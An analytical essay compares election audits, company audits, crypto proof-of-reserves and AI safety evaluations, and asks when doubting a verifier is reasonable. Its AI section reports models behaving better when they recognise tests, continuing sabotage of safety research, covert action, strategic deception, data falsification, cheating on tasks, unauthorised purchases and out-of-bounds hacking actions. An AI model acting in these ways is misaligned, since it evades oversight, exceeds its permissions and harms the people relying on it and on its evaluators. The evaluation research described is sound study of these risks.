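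The design probably exaggerates the drop. People who have just guessed 200,000 ballots will be more disappointed by a sample of 500 than people who never guessed, and no control group saw the number without guessing first. The participants were also younger and better educated than the public, and nobody explained the statistics to them. Earlier work by Traugott and Conrad (2012) found that information about audits improved confidence, so the harm may come from learning the sample size rather than from hearing about an audit. Even so, a third of the participants moved from a positive view to a negative one after learning the sample size, which should not have worried them.

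Their mistake is understandable, because in everyday life thoroughness usually means checking a large share of the whole. A proofreader who reads one page in ten thousand has not done the job. The required sample also shrinks as the lead grows, so auditors appear to do the least work on the clearest results. Even so, participants whose scenario had a sample in the thousands did not lose significantly less confidence than those whose scenario had a few dozen, though the study was too small to rule out a modest effect.

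Some doubters also want to know whether anything went wrong in the count. Suppose that machines misread 1,000 ballots out of five million. A sample of 600 has only about an 11% chance of including even one of them, so these doubters are right that it is too small for their purpose. It is still large enough for the auditors to confirm the winner, and they can ignore the 1,000 misread ballots because so few could not have overturned a 10-point lead.

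Dalela and colleagues were trying to describe the method fairly, but their own study materials overstated what the audit shows. Participants read that the auditors were "99% certain that the election outcome is correct", whereas a 1% risk limit means only that the audit would have caught a wrong outcome at least 99% of the time.

### Georgia's hand count

Georgia's 2020 presidential election was a test of whether checking every ballot would avoid the problem. State rules required an audit with a 10% risk limit. Joe Biden led Donald Trump by about 0.3 percentage points, so officials would have needed a sample of roughly 1.5 million ballots, according to the Carter Center's *The Georgia Risk-Limiting Audit/Hand Tally* (2020). The short formula gives an average sample of about 510,000 ballots for that lead, and 1.5 million is within the range that Ottoboni and colleagues recommend for finishing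 an audit in one round.

Finding 1.5 million particular ballots in storage boxes would have taken longer than counting all of them. The Carter Center, which sent 52 monitors to 25 counties, also reports that officials had done little to explain sampling to the public or the parties, and that even a meticulous sample would probably have met with suspicion. The state therefore counted every ballot, which amounts to an audit with a risk limit of zero.

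Two-person teams in all 159 Georgia counties sorted and counted just over five million ballots by hand. VotingWorks' *Risk-Limiting Audit Report* (2020), from the nonprofit that assisted the state, gives Biden 2,475,141 votes and Trump 2,462,857. The statewide margin differed from the machine count by 0.0099%, and no county's margin differed by more than 0.73%. The audit led some counties to discover memory cards they had never uploaded and correct their totals.

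VotingWorks cautioned that the audit confirmed the winner but not the exact margin. Georgia Secretary of State Brad Raffensperger went further, saying in his office's *Historic First Statewide Audit of Paper Ballots Upholds Result of Presidential Race* (2020) that the audit had reaffirmed that the new voting system "accurately counted and reported results". He later said it had proved that "no votes were flipped".

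*When Audits and Recounts Distract from Election Integrity* (Stark, 2024) argues that the hand count could not support such claims. The criticism carries weight because Stark introduced risk-limiting audits. Stark finds no evidence that the wrong candidate won, but says the counts are not evidence that the right one did.

The main objection is that the paper itself could be wrong. Most people who voted in person in Georgia chose their candidates on a touchscreen, which printed a summary in words and a QR code for the scanner. A hacked or misconfigured device could have printed a different choice from the one the voter made, and even a perfect hand count would then reproduce the error. Only voters could notice, and the Carter Center cites a University of Michigan study in which 40% checked their printouts and only 6% caught deliberate errors. In surveys, 90% of Georgia voters said they had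 reviewed theirs.

Stark also found that officials had not kept track of the ballots. In Fulton County, which includes most of Atlanta, at least 11 tally sheets from the hand count were left out of the reported totals. The machine recount counted a run of 214 printed ballots twice and some hand-marked ballots three times. In one precinct, Trump had 193 election-day votes in the original count, 162 in the machine recount and 243 in the hand count. Without a physical inventory to compare with the totals, nobody can show that each valid ballot was counted exactly once. Stark calls auditing such a record "security theater".

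Adding the 11 sheets missing from the tally would have increased Biden's lead by only 706 votes. The sheets held more than 3,900 votes, which Stark compares with a statewide lead of less than 12,000, but those votes were split between the two candidates. Without the sheets, Biden's hand-counted margin in Fulton was 345 votes smaller than his machine-counted margin, and with them it would have been 361 votes larger. The missing sheets show that the bookkeeping was poor, but they give little reason to think that Trump won.

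The doubt about the printed slips is harder to dismiss. For incorrect slips to have produced the wrong outcome, devices would have had to change more than 6,000 votes from Trump to Biden. If 6% of the affected voters had noticed, around 370 people would have had a reason to complain. According to Stark, Georgia had no procedure for logging or investigating such complaints, so the lack of a recorded pattern is weak evidence that the slips were correct.

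Georgia's officials have a substantial case of their own. People read the words on the slips and machines read the codes, and the two methods gave almost the same margin across five million ballots. The Carter Center thought this should ease concerns about the equipment. The Georgia Secretary of State's *Raffensperger Announces Results of Ballot Image Audit* reports that the state has since used software to compare the words and codes directly, on images of all 5,297,262 ballots from the 2024 general election. The software found no mismatches between them, and discrepancies of any kind on just 87 ballots. The Georgia Secretary of State's *New Georgia Audit Reveals Every Ballot Error Came from Hand-Marked Ballots* (2026) presents the results of a similar check of the June 2026 runoffs as evidence that hand-marked ballots carry more risk.

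The evidence that the machines read the paper correctly is strong, but it does not answer Stark's objection. A device that printed the wrong name in both words and code would pass an image audit, because the two would match. The same method easily finds errors on hand-marked ballots, since people make faint or stray marks. Comparing the two kinds of ballot this way therefore favors printed ballots, because the method cannot detect their most serious possible fault. Verified Voting, a nonprofit that helped Georgia introduce its audits, had told the state in a letter that a risk-limiting audit checks only the counting of the paper ballots.

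Colorado officials, like Georgia's, have drawn a wide conclusion from a narrow audit. An audit of the governor's race provides no evidence about who won the race for sheriff. Stark points out that Colorado audits two contests in each jurisdiction, but the state's website describes the audit as a reason to trust official results generally.

The full count did not end the dispute, and much of the continuing disbelief was partisan. In November 2026, Fulton's 2020 ballots, which the FBI had seized earlier that year, were still the subject of court orders (PBS News, *Georgia's Fulton County ordered to give copy of 2020 election records*, 2026). The earlier model predicts continuing disbelief among people who distrust the auditors. With the same starting figures of 30% belief and 20% trust, a perfect count of every ballot would leave a doubter's belief in the result at 34.9%, compared with 34.3%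 after an audit with a 10% risk limit. A full count could raise belief further only if the visible effort also made the auditors seem more trustworthy.

### Reasonable assurance in company accounts

Accountants have struggled with the same problem for much longer. When auditors approve a company's annual accounts, they usually conclude that the accounts are fair "in all material respects". International auditing standards call their level of confidence "reasonable assurance", which is high but not a guarantee. Unlike a risk limit, it has no number attached. Auditors test samples of transactions, examine the company's controls and question its managers, then judge whether they have enough evidence. Even auditors who follow the standards can miss clever forgery or collusion among employees.

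The word "material" is a second restriction. A misstatement is material if it could reasonably be expected to influence the decisions of people who rely on the accounts. Auditors often start from a rule of thumb such as 5% of pre-tax profit. For a company earning $100 million, they would plan their work to find errors of about $5 million, and an employee could steal $1 million without making the accounts materially wrong. Smaller sums can be material too, for instance if they turn a loss into a profit. Materiality resembles the margin in an election audit. In both cases the verifier looks for errors big enough to change a decision and may miss smaller ones.

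Many readers wrongly take a clean audit opinion to mean that nobody has committed fraud or that the company is a safe investment. A company's accounts can be accurate even when it is badly run and in decline. Since the 1970s, accountants have used the term "expectation gap" for the difference between what an audit establishes and what readers take it to establish.

Brenda Porter's 1993 study in New Zealand, *An Empirical Study of the Audit Expectation-Performance Gap*, suggests that public ignorance explains only part of the gap. Porter asked auditors, company officials, financial professionals and members of the public what duties auditors should have and how well they performed them. Expectations that auditors could not reasonably meet made up 34% of the gap. Another 50% came from duties that the public could reasonably expect but professional standards did not require, and 16% came from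 auditors falling short of existing standards. Porter judged whether a duty was reasonable mainly by whether it would be worth its cost, and the exact split depends on that judgment. But teaching the public what an audit is would at best remove the unreasonable expectations, and closing the rest of the gap would require wider or better audits.

The profession has often tried to explain what an audit does. In 1988 the American standard-setters replaced a terse audit report with a longer one that distinguished the managers' responsibilities from the auditor's and mentioned reasonable assurance. The British researchers Hatherly, Innes and Brown tested similar wording before Britain adopted it. In *The Expanded Audit Report* (1991), they found that it changed readers' views, and that some of the changes brought readers closer to what auditors actually do. But readers also became more positive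 about matters the added text had not addressed. The longer report seems to have improved their general impression of the audit, which does little to correct an exaggerated idea of what auditors promise.

Later evidence is more discouraging. Gold, Gronewold and Pott (2012), in *The ISA 700 Auditor's Report and the Audit Expectation Gap*, gave German auditors, financial analysts and students either a full report with explanations of the auditor's role or the bare opinion. Auditors and the other readers disagreed about the auditor's responsibilities in both versions, and the explanations did not significantly narrow the gap. Readers may ignore standard wording because it is the same for every company. Regulators have since required many auditors to describe the particular risks they focused on, but these descriptions do not directly show investors how much assurance the opinion provides. On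 this evidence, longer reports can correct some misunderstandings but do not reliably close the gap.

### Proof of reserves

An accurate check can also mislead if it addresses too narrow a question. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022 after using customers' money for other purposes. Customers of other exchanges wanted to know whether their deposits were still there, so several exchanges published "proof of reserves".

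Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange, hired the South African office of the accounting firm Mazars. The accountants compared the bitcoin in wallets Binance controlled with the bitcoin it owed customers at a single moment on November 22, 2022. They reported that Binance's holdings covered 101% of what it owed, counting bitcoin it had lent to customers against other collateral, and 97% without those loans.

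The work was an "agreed-upon procedures" engagement, in which the client and the accountant decide in advance which checks the accountant will perform. The accountant then reports the results and gives no opinion on anything else. Mazars said it was not providing an audit or any other form of assurance.

A check that compares an exchange's coins only with what it owes customers can miss its other debts. Suppose an exchange owes its customers 100 coins and holds 101, but also owes a lender 30. It passes with 101% coverage, although its debts exceed its coins by 29. An exchange could also borrow coins the day before the check and return them the day after. Only an examination of all its debts, other assets and internal controls would show whether it could pay everyone.

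Customers were asking whether their money was safe, and a headline figure of 101% sounded like an answer. In mid-December, about a week after the Binance report, Mazars stopped producing proof-of-reserves reports for all its cryptocurrency clients, citing concern about how the public understood them. The following March, the US audit regulator warned investors that such reports are not audits. Binance did not collapse, and critics mostly accepted the arithmetic but objected that the report left out most of what a depositor would need to know.

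The disclaimers were accurate and easy to find, but they competed for readers' attention with the phrase "proof of reserves" and a percentage above 100. A verifier that agrees to a narrow check can foresee that its client will gain most of the public credibility of an audit while facing only a small part of the scrutiny.

### "No dangerous capability found"

AI evaluators report in similarly limited terms. A typical finding might be that testers using certain tools and a certain number of attempts over two weeks did not get a particular version of a model to give useful help with a biological weapon. A company might shorten this to "independent experts tested the model for biological risks", and a newspaper might shorten it again to "experts find model safe". Each version drops conditions a careful reader would need. Auditors' experience suggests that many people will hear "safe" even when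 the evaluator's wording is exact, and that extra paragraphs of explanation may not prevent this.

The public may misunderstand AI evaluations more than election audits, because an evaluation's result has no comparable definition. Election auditors know how many ballots exist and can sample from all of them at random. Nobody has a list of everything people might ask a model to do, so evaluators choose tasks by judgment and cannot calculate a risk limit. AI has no settled equivalent of materiality either. Readers could at least learn from Brundage and colleagues' four levels of assurance how much an evaluator had taken on trust, but not how much danger the evaluator would accept.

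The sample sizes that wrongly alarmed Dalela's participants would also deserve more suspicion in an AI evaluation. If evaluators could draw 600 requests at random from everything users will ask, and the model handled all of them safely, they could be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than about one request in 200. An error rate of that size would not change the result of an election with a 10-point lead. But at that rate, a model that answers a million requests a day would fail 5,000 times a day, and for the worst kinds of misuse a single failure might be enough to cause serious harm.

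## When doubting an AI safety evaluation is reasonable

In the earlier worked examples, a reliable verifier had a 1% or 5% chance of passing a dangerous system. Even honest and careful AI evaluators cannot guarantee a figure like that, as election auditors can, so a person who fully trusts an evaluator may still have good reason to doubt its verdict. Much of the evidence for such doubts comes from developers and evaluators themselves.

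### Dangerous abilities that testers fail to find

A test can show that a model has an ability if the model completes the task, but it is much harder to show that an ability is missing. A model that fails may have lacked the right tools, clear instructions or enough attempts, and someone else may supply them later. Evaluators call drawing out a model's best performance "elicitation", and they can never be sure they have done enough of it.

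Tests of behavior can also miss problems that appear in situations they don't cover. The British government's AI Security Institute tested whether models would sabotage AI safety research unprompted, and none did. When it instead tested whether models would continue sabotage that was already under way, most sometimes did, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 7% of the time. Reporting only the first result would have been accurate but far too reassuring.

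Tests can also be too easy. In June, METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not find an upper limit to the model's abilities. METR still judged, based partly on a small amount of information from Anthropic, that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. METR had already had difficulty measuring an earlier model, Mythos Preview. According to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*, METR estimated that Mythos Preview could complete half of the tasks that would take a person at least 16 hours, with a margin of error from 8.5 to 55 hours.

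METR has responded by drawing on more kinds of evidence. For its September review of Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) ran only a few tests of its own and relied mainly on background trends and on what Anthropic supplied: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. This is a sensible way to study a model that outgrows the available tests, but it makes the conclusion depend more on Anthropic's honesty.

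### Models that recognize a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Models learn to reason about their circumstances because this helps them complete tasks, and many test scenarios look artificial. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, an explainer for policymakers, describes two ways this can make a result misleading. A model might hold back in a test of dangerous abilities, or behave better in a test of its conduct than it would in ordinary use.

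AI models now commonly recognize when they are being tested. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes results from Apollo Research, an evaluator that specializes in deception by AI models. Astra's written reasoning mentioned being tested in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest, compared with 27.7% at the high setting for an earlier model, GPT-5.5. Anthropic uses a different measure, in which an investigator examines the model's internal activity and a judge rates whether awareness of a test shaped a choice the model made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), an essay urging the company to publish more, reports that this happened in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. The two companies' figures are not comparable, and neither measures how much the model's behavior would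 have changed if it had not noticed the test.

A few experiments have measured that change. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes one on OpenAI's older o3 model. When researchers edited out o3's reasoning about being tested, the rate at which it acted covertly against its instructions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such reasoning, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. Awareness of being tested was improving o3's behavior, so a test that ignored this effect would have understated how often the model acted covertly.

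The size of the effect varies between models. For Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic found much more awareness than in previous models but "only modest behavioral effects". *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a large effect from a small test. In a task that tempted models to cheat, adding a sentence that said the task was part of a benchmark cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% to 7%. The same sentence cut Fable 5.1's cheating only from 57% to 53%. The test used one artificial task and took a couple of days, and peralice calls the result very tentative. Still, it suggests that evaluators cannot assume the next model will respond to being tested as the last one did.

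Apollo has twice declined to treat its own results as reassuring. In February 2026 it declined to give any formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, according to Apollo Research's *Scheming research*. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* notes that the model's system card gave strong evaluation awareness as a reason. Apollo also had little time, since it received its first version of the model on January 24 and the card came out on February 5. In September, Apollo reported low rates of misbehavior by Astra. It added that, given the model's evaluation awareness and a three-day testing period, these rates were not substantial evidence about whether the model was aligned, meaning whether it reliably pursues what its developers intend.

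Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. When UK AISI put Astra through difficult simulated hacking exercises, the model sometimes attacked outside software projects that it should have left alone. In its reasoning, it often considered that the environment might be fake, and it sometimes correctly spotted flaws in the simulation. If Astra attacked only because it knew that nobody could be hurt, the result is much less alarming. UK AISI does not yet know whether that is the reason, and it warns that other companies' models have wrongly described real environments as simulated before going beyond their instructions.

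Evaluators are trying to make tests more realistic. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks that its employees had given to earlier models and had Astra carry out the next step of each. Astra seriously misbehaved in 34 of them, compared with 73 for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of these tasks, far less than in Apollo's scenarios. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model showed this awareness, Astra's advantage grew slightly. That counts against the idea that Astra merely behaved well when it noticed a test, although models can notice a test without saying so. Apollo reports that Anthropic found unstated awareness in Mythos Preview in 6.5% of cases and stated awareness in only 0.8%.

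### What outside evaluators get to see

Detecting unspoken awareness requires access to a model's internal activity, which outside evaluators rarely get. They also often cannot tell from behavior alone whether a false statement was a mistake or deliberate deception. Apollo could read Astra's reasoning on two of its three days with the model. It had no such access to GPT-5.6 Sol, so it had to compare Astra's awareness with that of the older GPT-5.5. Short evaluations also leave little time to follow up a strange result, and METR had ten business days with Mythos 5.1.

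Apollo wants outside evaluators to have the same kinds of access as a company's own testers, including the means to suppress a model's awareness of being tested. Apollo would benefit from such a rule, but the o3 experiment supports its case, because researchers had to be able to edit the model's reasoning to run it. When METR assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it considered the risk that a model would sabotage work at the company that developed it, and concluded that a convincing assessment of that risk might require much closer collaboration with OpenAI.

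Fuller access is possible. In November, METR (2026) published a short review of Mythos 5.2 and referred readers to a separate assessment of Anthropic that drew on "much more internal information". Readers therefore need to know how much access a review was based on, and reports have often left this out. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to early 2025 on how fully they described the circumstances of the evaluation. On a scale from 0 to 2, the reports averaged 0.35 for describing the evaluators' access and resources. The scores measure disclosure, not the quality of the testing, and METR's recent summaries disclose more than most of the reports in that sample.

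People with no special access can check even less. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Claude Fable 5 refused nearly every biology and cybersecurity question from the testing firm Vals AI, because Anthropic had added safeguards in those fields. Independent testers could not access Mythos 5, the version with fewer restrictions. The safeguards that protect the public therefore also prevent outsiders from measuring the abilities that worry people most.

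### Changes after the test

Developers keep changing a model and its software after the test, and Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. METR's September 23 observations on Mythos 5.2 concerned an early version, and Anthropic released the model on November 9. OpenAI published Astra's system card on September 3 and revised it three times later that month. The revisions corrected health scores that a faulty test set-up had distorted and added a section on Dots, a new product that turns Astra into an always-on assistant.

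One remedy is to update the published results, as OpenAI did. METR has also tried to build in a margin by estimating the most a developer's models might be able to do over the following six months. That works if progress stays on trend. But abilities may change suddenly as models grow, a possibility that Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among the limits of its own analysis.

The same model can also be more or less dangerous depending on how people use it. OpenAI placed its models in simulated office software and counted outcomes such as leaked data or unapproved purchases. In the purchasing tests, GPT-5.6 Sol made unauthorized transactions 38.0% of the time. The rate fell to 7.4% when OpenAI gave it its default instructions, which tell it when to ask for approval. A business that left out those instructions would be running a much riskier system.

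Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two products are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards and is available to everyone, while organizations must apply to use Mythos. Calling "the model" safe or dangerous would be an incomplete description of either product. Much also depends on how well the company screens applicants, guards the model against theft and supervises its own staff's use of it, which no test of the model alone can show.

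### Whether a verdict can carry a probability

The contrast with a ballot audit is sharp.

| | Risk-limiting ballot audit | AI safety evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| What testers sample from | A full list of the ballots | Tasks chosen by judgment, or a sample of past use |
| What counts as a wrong result | The reported winner actually lost | Sometimes a written threshold, often a judgment |
| Effect of checking on the evidence | None | The model may behave differently |
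| After the check | The ballots stay the same | The model, its safeguards and its uses change |
| If the evidence is weak | A full hand count | No equivalent |
| Chance of missing a serious problem | At most the risk limit | Unknown |

The ballot audit's guarantee depends on a sound paper record. Georgia could not fully demonstrate that it had one in 2020, but election officials know how to keep such a record.

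Evaluators can still attach probabilities to narrow statements. In one of Apollo's tests, Astra could falsify data in a simulated research project, and did so in 17 of 10,000 runs. In another 20,000 runs, the instructions explained the harm inaccurate data would do, and Astra never falsified any. This gives 95% confidence that the true rate under those instructions is below about 0.015%, or 1 in 6,700. The calculation is sound, but it applies only to those instructions. Without the explanation, the observed rate was about 11 times that limit.

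Companies sometimes omit details that readers need for even a narrow calculation. Two Stanford researchers told Fortune (2026) that Astra's system card did not give the number of questions in OpenAI's internal test of how often the model makes things up. Without that number, readers cannot calculate a margin of error.

Evaluators can only judge the broad question of whether a model is safe to release. Anthropic's risk report uses phrases such as "very unlikely" and "somewhat unlikely". In September, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing recent incidents in cybersecurity tests. In one incident, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Changing the estimate was reasonable,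 but readers cannot tell whether "low" means one chance in a hundred or one in a million. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) similarly complains that Anthropic does not say what result would have put Mythos 5.2 over the next threshold for biological danger.

This means that nobody knows f, the chance in the earlier probability model that a reliable verifier passes an unsafe system. Suppose f is 50% rather than 5%. A listener who starts with a 30% belief that the system is safe, and is 90% sure that the verifier is reliable, would then end at about 44% after a pass instead of 75%. A doubter with the same starting belief but only 20% trust in the verifier would end at about 32% instead of 35%. The technical weaknesses of AI tests should therefore matter most to people who trust the evaluators, because deep skeptics already give a pass very little weight.

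### What imperfect tests have found

Defenders of AI testing can reply that a test doesn't need a known error rate to be useful. A smoke detector that misses some fires is still worth having, as long as people don't take a silent alarm as proof that there is no fire.

The release of Astra is a well-documented example. OpenAI had defined in advance what it would treat as a "Critical" level of hacking ability. It explained before the launch that a model could qualify in two ways, one of which was to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. During development, OpenAI concluded that Astra might reach that level. It then encrypted the model's files, limited early use by its own staff, and paused work that did not meet the new rules. It also extended its monitoring for misbehavior to cover outside customers' use of Astra whenever the model was operating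 software tools. OpenAI still released Astra, so the tests changed only the conditions of the release. The company also ran these tests itself, and skeptics may think that it set the threshold where it suited the company.

Outside testers found problems too. In UK AISI's simulated hacking exercises, Astra took out-of-bounds actions in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions did not mention internet access. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, the number fell to 2 of 500. Anyone who deploys the model can use that finding, whatever the rate of such actions in ordinary use.

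Outsiders can also partly check a developer's alarming claims. Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview because of the model's hacking ability, and some skeptics thought the company was exaggerating. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, but no clear practical gain in finding them.

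All these examples are findings of danger, so the main objections to a clean result do not apply to them. A tester who sees a model break into a system has clearly not failed to elicit the ability. The model might act differently outside a test, but an informed reader can generally rely more on a finding of danger than on a clean result.

### Doubts that experts share and doubts that rest on error

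Experts accept some conclusions of these evaluations and dispute others. Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 stayed below the biological threshold, and tentatively agrees that the risk from misalignment is low. But he disputes Anthropic's decision that the model had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, pointing to METR's estimate that AI was already making Anthropic's research about 1.9 times faster. He and Anthropic disagree mainly about how much acceleration should count as dangerous, and better measurement alone would not settle that.

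A member of the public who says "they only found nothing because they didn't look hard enough" is making a point that METR makes about its own tests. It is equally reasonable to doubt that a company's results still apply after several updates, or to ask how a test of a model could show whether its developer keeps it secure. Apollo's statements about Opus 4.6 and Astra support the suspicion that a model might behave well because it knows it is being watched.

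Other doubts come from misreading the evidence. In one OpenAI test, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around warnings or access restrictions in 64% of runs. Every situation in that test put an obstacle in the model's path, so the figure does not show how often the model ignores warnings in ordinary work. In the replayed coding tasks, the same model seriously misbehaved about once in 740 tasks. Headlines exaggerate the danger when they present results from deliberately difficult tests as everyday failure rates, just as "experts find model safe" exaggerates the reassurance.

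Treating a weak test as evidence of danger is also a mistake. Apollo said that Astra's low rates of misbehavior revealed little about the model's alignment "or misalignment". A reader who was unsure about Astra before seeing those results should be about as unsure afterwards. Recognizing a test doesn't prove that a model has something to hide, since a capable and honest model could also notice that a scenario is unrealistic.

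Evaluators' published findings contradict the belief that they approve everything. Apollo reported in May 2025 that an early version of Claude Opus 4 engaged in strategic deception more than any other leading model it had studied. Apollo also withheld a verdict on Opus 4.6. An evaluator that approved everything would have had no reason to do either. These cases should raise a doubter's trust in Apollo, though by less if the doubter suspects that companies kept worse findings confidential.

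## Who chooses and pays the verifier

Skeptics have some grounds for suspicion, because an AI company usually chooses who evaluates its models and often pays for the work. Factories and listed companies have also long hired their own auditors, and researchers have measured how this affects what the auditors report.

### How a client can bend a verdict

An auditor who finds a serious problem may lose the client by reporting it. Let V be the profit the auditor expects from future work, d the chance that a bad report would cost the auditor that work, c the chance that someone would expose a false pass, and L the auditor's loss from exposure. A purely self-interested auditor gives a false pass when:

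d × V > c × L

Suppose an auditor's future work is worth $100,000 and a bad report has a 50% chance of ending it. Reporting honestly then costs the auditor $50,000 on average. If a false pass has a 2% chance of being exposed, and exposure would cost $1 million, lying costs only $20,000 on average. The fee for the current job doesn't affect this comparison, because the auditor usually collects it either way. The pressure to lie comes from the hope of being hired again, by this client or by others looking for a lenient auditor.

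Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, cite evidence from credit ratings that who pays a verifier can affect its findings. Strobl and Xia compared two agencies' ratings of the same companies, where one agency was paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by companies plausibly had more business at stake.

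An auditor's bias toward a client need not be deliberate. Bazerman, Morgan and Loewenstein argued in 1997 that people deeply involved in a client's interests cannot psychologically stay impartial. Such an auditor would sincerely see a doubtful case as acceptable, so the threat of a fine might change little.

A company can get a misleading verdict even from unbiased evaluators. Suppose each evaluator has a 20% chance of missing a danger, and a developer consults up to five of them in confidence, stopping at the first pass. If their errors are independent, an unsafe system will get a pass 67% of the time. In the earlier probability model, a listener who fully trusts the evaluators and starts with a 30% belief in safety should reach 68% after a pass if the developer consulted only one evaluator, but only 39% if it shopped around. Outsiders rarely know which happened. A listener who thinks the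 two equally likely should reach about 50%, so a developer that consulted one evaluator and published the result still loses much of the trust it deserves.

Something similar has happened on Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks chatbots by users' votes. Meta privately tested 27 variants there before releasing its Llama 4 models, according to research by Singh and colleagues cited in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026). In the researchers' simulations, testing 20 variants raised the expected best score by about 50 points. The best score would overstate the model's quality even if every voter judged fairly.

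### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Duflo and colleagues ran the strongest test of these incentives, a two-year field experiment in Gujarat, India. Since 1996, highly polluting plants there had been required to hire auditors, who measured air and water pollution in three seasons each year and reported to the state regulator. The rules looked strict, because a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed inaccurate reports.

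Yet regulators, auditors and plants all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Plants said they paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, although a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Some auditors had evidently skipped measurements.

The experiment covered 473 plants, and the researchers randomly assigned about half to a new system. Under this system, they chose each plant's auditor at random and paid a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Staff from independent engineering colleges then re-measured a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay also depended on accuracy, with the most accurate half of the auditors earning 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earning 35,000.

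Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, while re-checks found that 59% did. The auditors' readings also bunched just under the limit, presumably because a narrow pass attracts less attention than an excellent one. Across all pollutants, the new system made false reports of compliance about 80% less likely.

The table uses the published estimates to calculate how informative a clean report was. It assumes that auditors never reported a clean reading as dirty, so the third row gives minimum figures and the last row gives maximum figures.

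| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit, according to re-checks | 56% | 62% |
| Readings within the limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Chance that an auditor passed a reading over the limit | 65% | 14% |
| Belief that a reading was within the limit after a clean report, starting from 30% | 40% | 75% |

Skeptics therefore had good reason to discount a clean report under the old system. The regulator also discounted the reports and reviewed them mostly as a formality.

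Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more honestly at the plants in the new one, so better auditors joining the scheme can't explain the difference. The difference also suggests that much of the false reporting was deliberate, since honest mistakes would be less likely to follow the payment rules so closely.

Plants in the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than the comparison group's. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of that gap, and limiting their influence reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. Most of the improvement came from the worst polluters, who faced the regulator's harshest penalties.

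The researchers introduced all the changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Random assignment brought d in the formula close to zero, since a plant could no longer drop an auditor over a bad report. Re-checks raised c, and better-paid work gave auditors more to lose. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, just as the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests that pay mattered. But the researchers didn't randomize the bonuses separately, so something else may have contributed to the jump.

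The new system did not end false reporting. For airborne particles, 39% of auditors' readings still fell just under the limit, compared with 14% of the re-checks. The method also depended on a second team being able to measure the pollution again within days. Duflo and colleagues studied auditors and plants and showed that the reports became more trustworthy, but nobody tested whether people living near the plants trusted them more.

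### Choosing the auditor versus paying

*Selection, Payment, and Information Assessment in Social Audits*, published in *Manufacturing & Service Operations Management* in 2026, reports an experiment on social audits, which check whether a company's suppliers behave responsibly, for instance in how they treat workers. Participants playing auditors saw imperfect information about a supplier and decided what to report, for real rewards. The researchers varied whether the supplier chose the auditor, paid the auditor, or both, whereas the Gujarat experiment had changed selection and payment together.

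Auditors were more lenient when the supplier had both chosen and paid them, especially when the information pointed to bad practices, but not when the supplier had only paid them. The lenient auditors seem to have been returning a favor, since being chosen did not make them more likely to believe the supplier's practices were good.

If this finding holds outside the experiment, companies could keep paying for their audits as long as someone else chose the auditor. That would help in AI, where developers have most of the money. But participants in an experiment don't depend on a client for next year's income, and a real auditor may hope for other work from the company it audits even if that company didn't choose it. The finding is a good reason to deal with selection first, but it is weaker evidence that payment is harmless.

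Listeners may also judge an evaluator's independence by who paid for the work rather than by how the company chose the evaluator. Payment by the company is damaging and quick to state. The selection process takes longer to explain, and outsiders often can't find out how it worked.

### Enron and the inspection of auditors

In 2000, the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting and other work. Enron went bankrupt in December 2001, soon after admitting that it had overstated several years of profits. Andersen staff had shredded Enron documents, and in June 2002 a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then Andersen had lost its clients and stopped auditing. The firm as a whole had far more to lose from exposure than Enron was worth to it, but the partners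 who handled the account had careers tied to keeping it.

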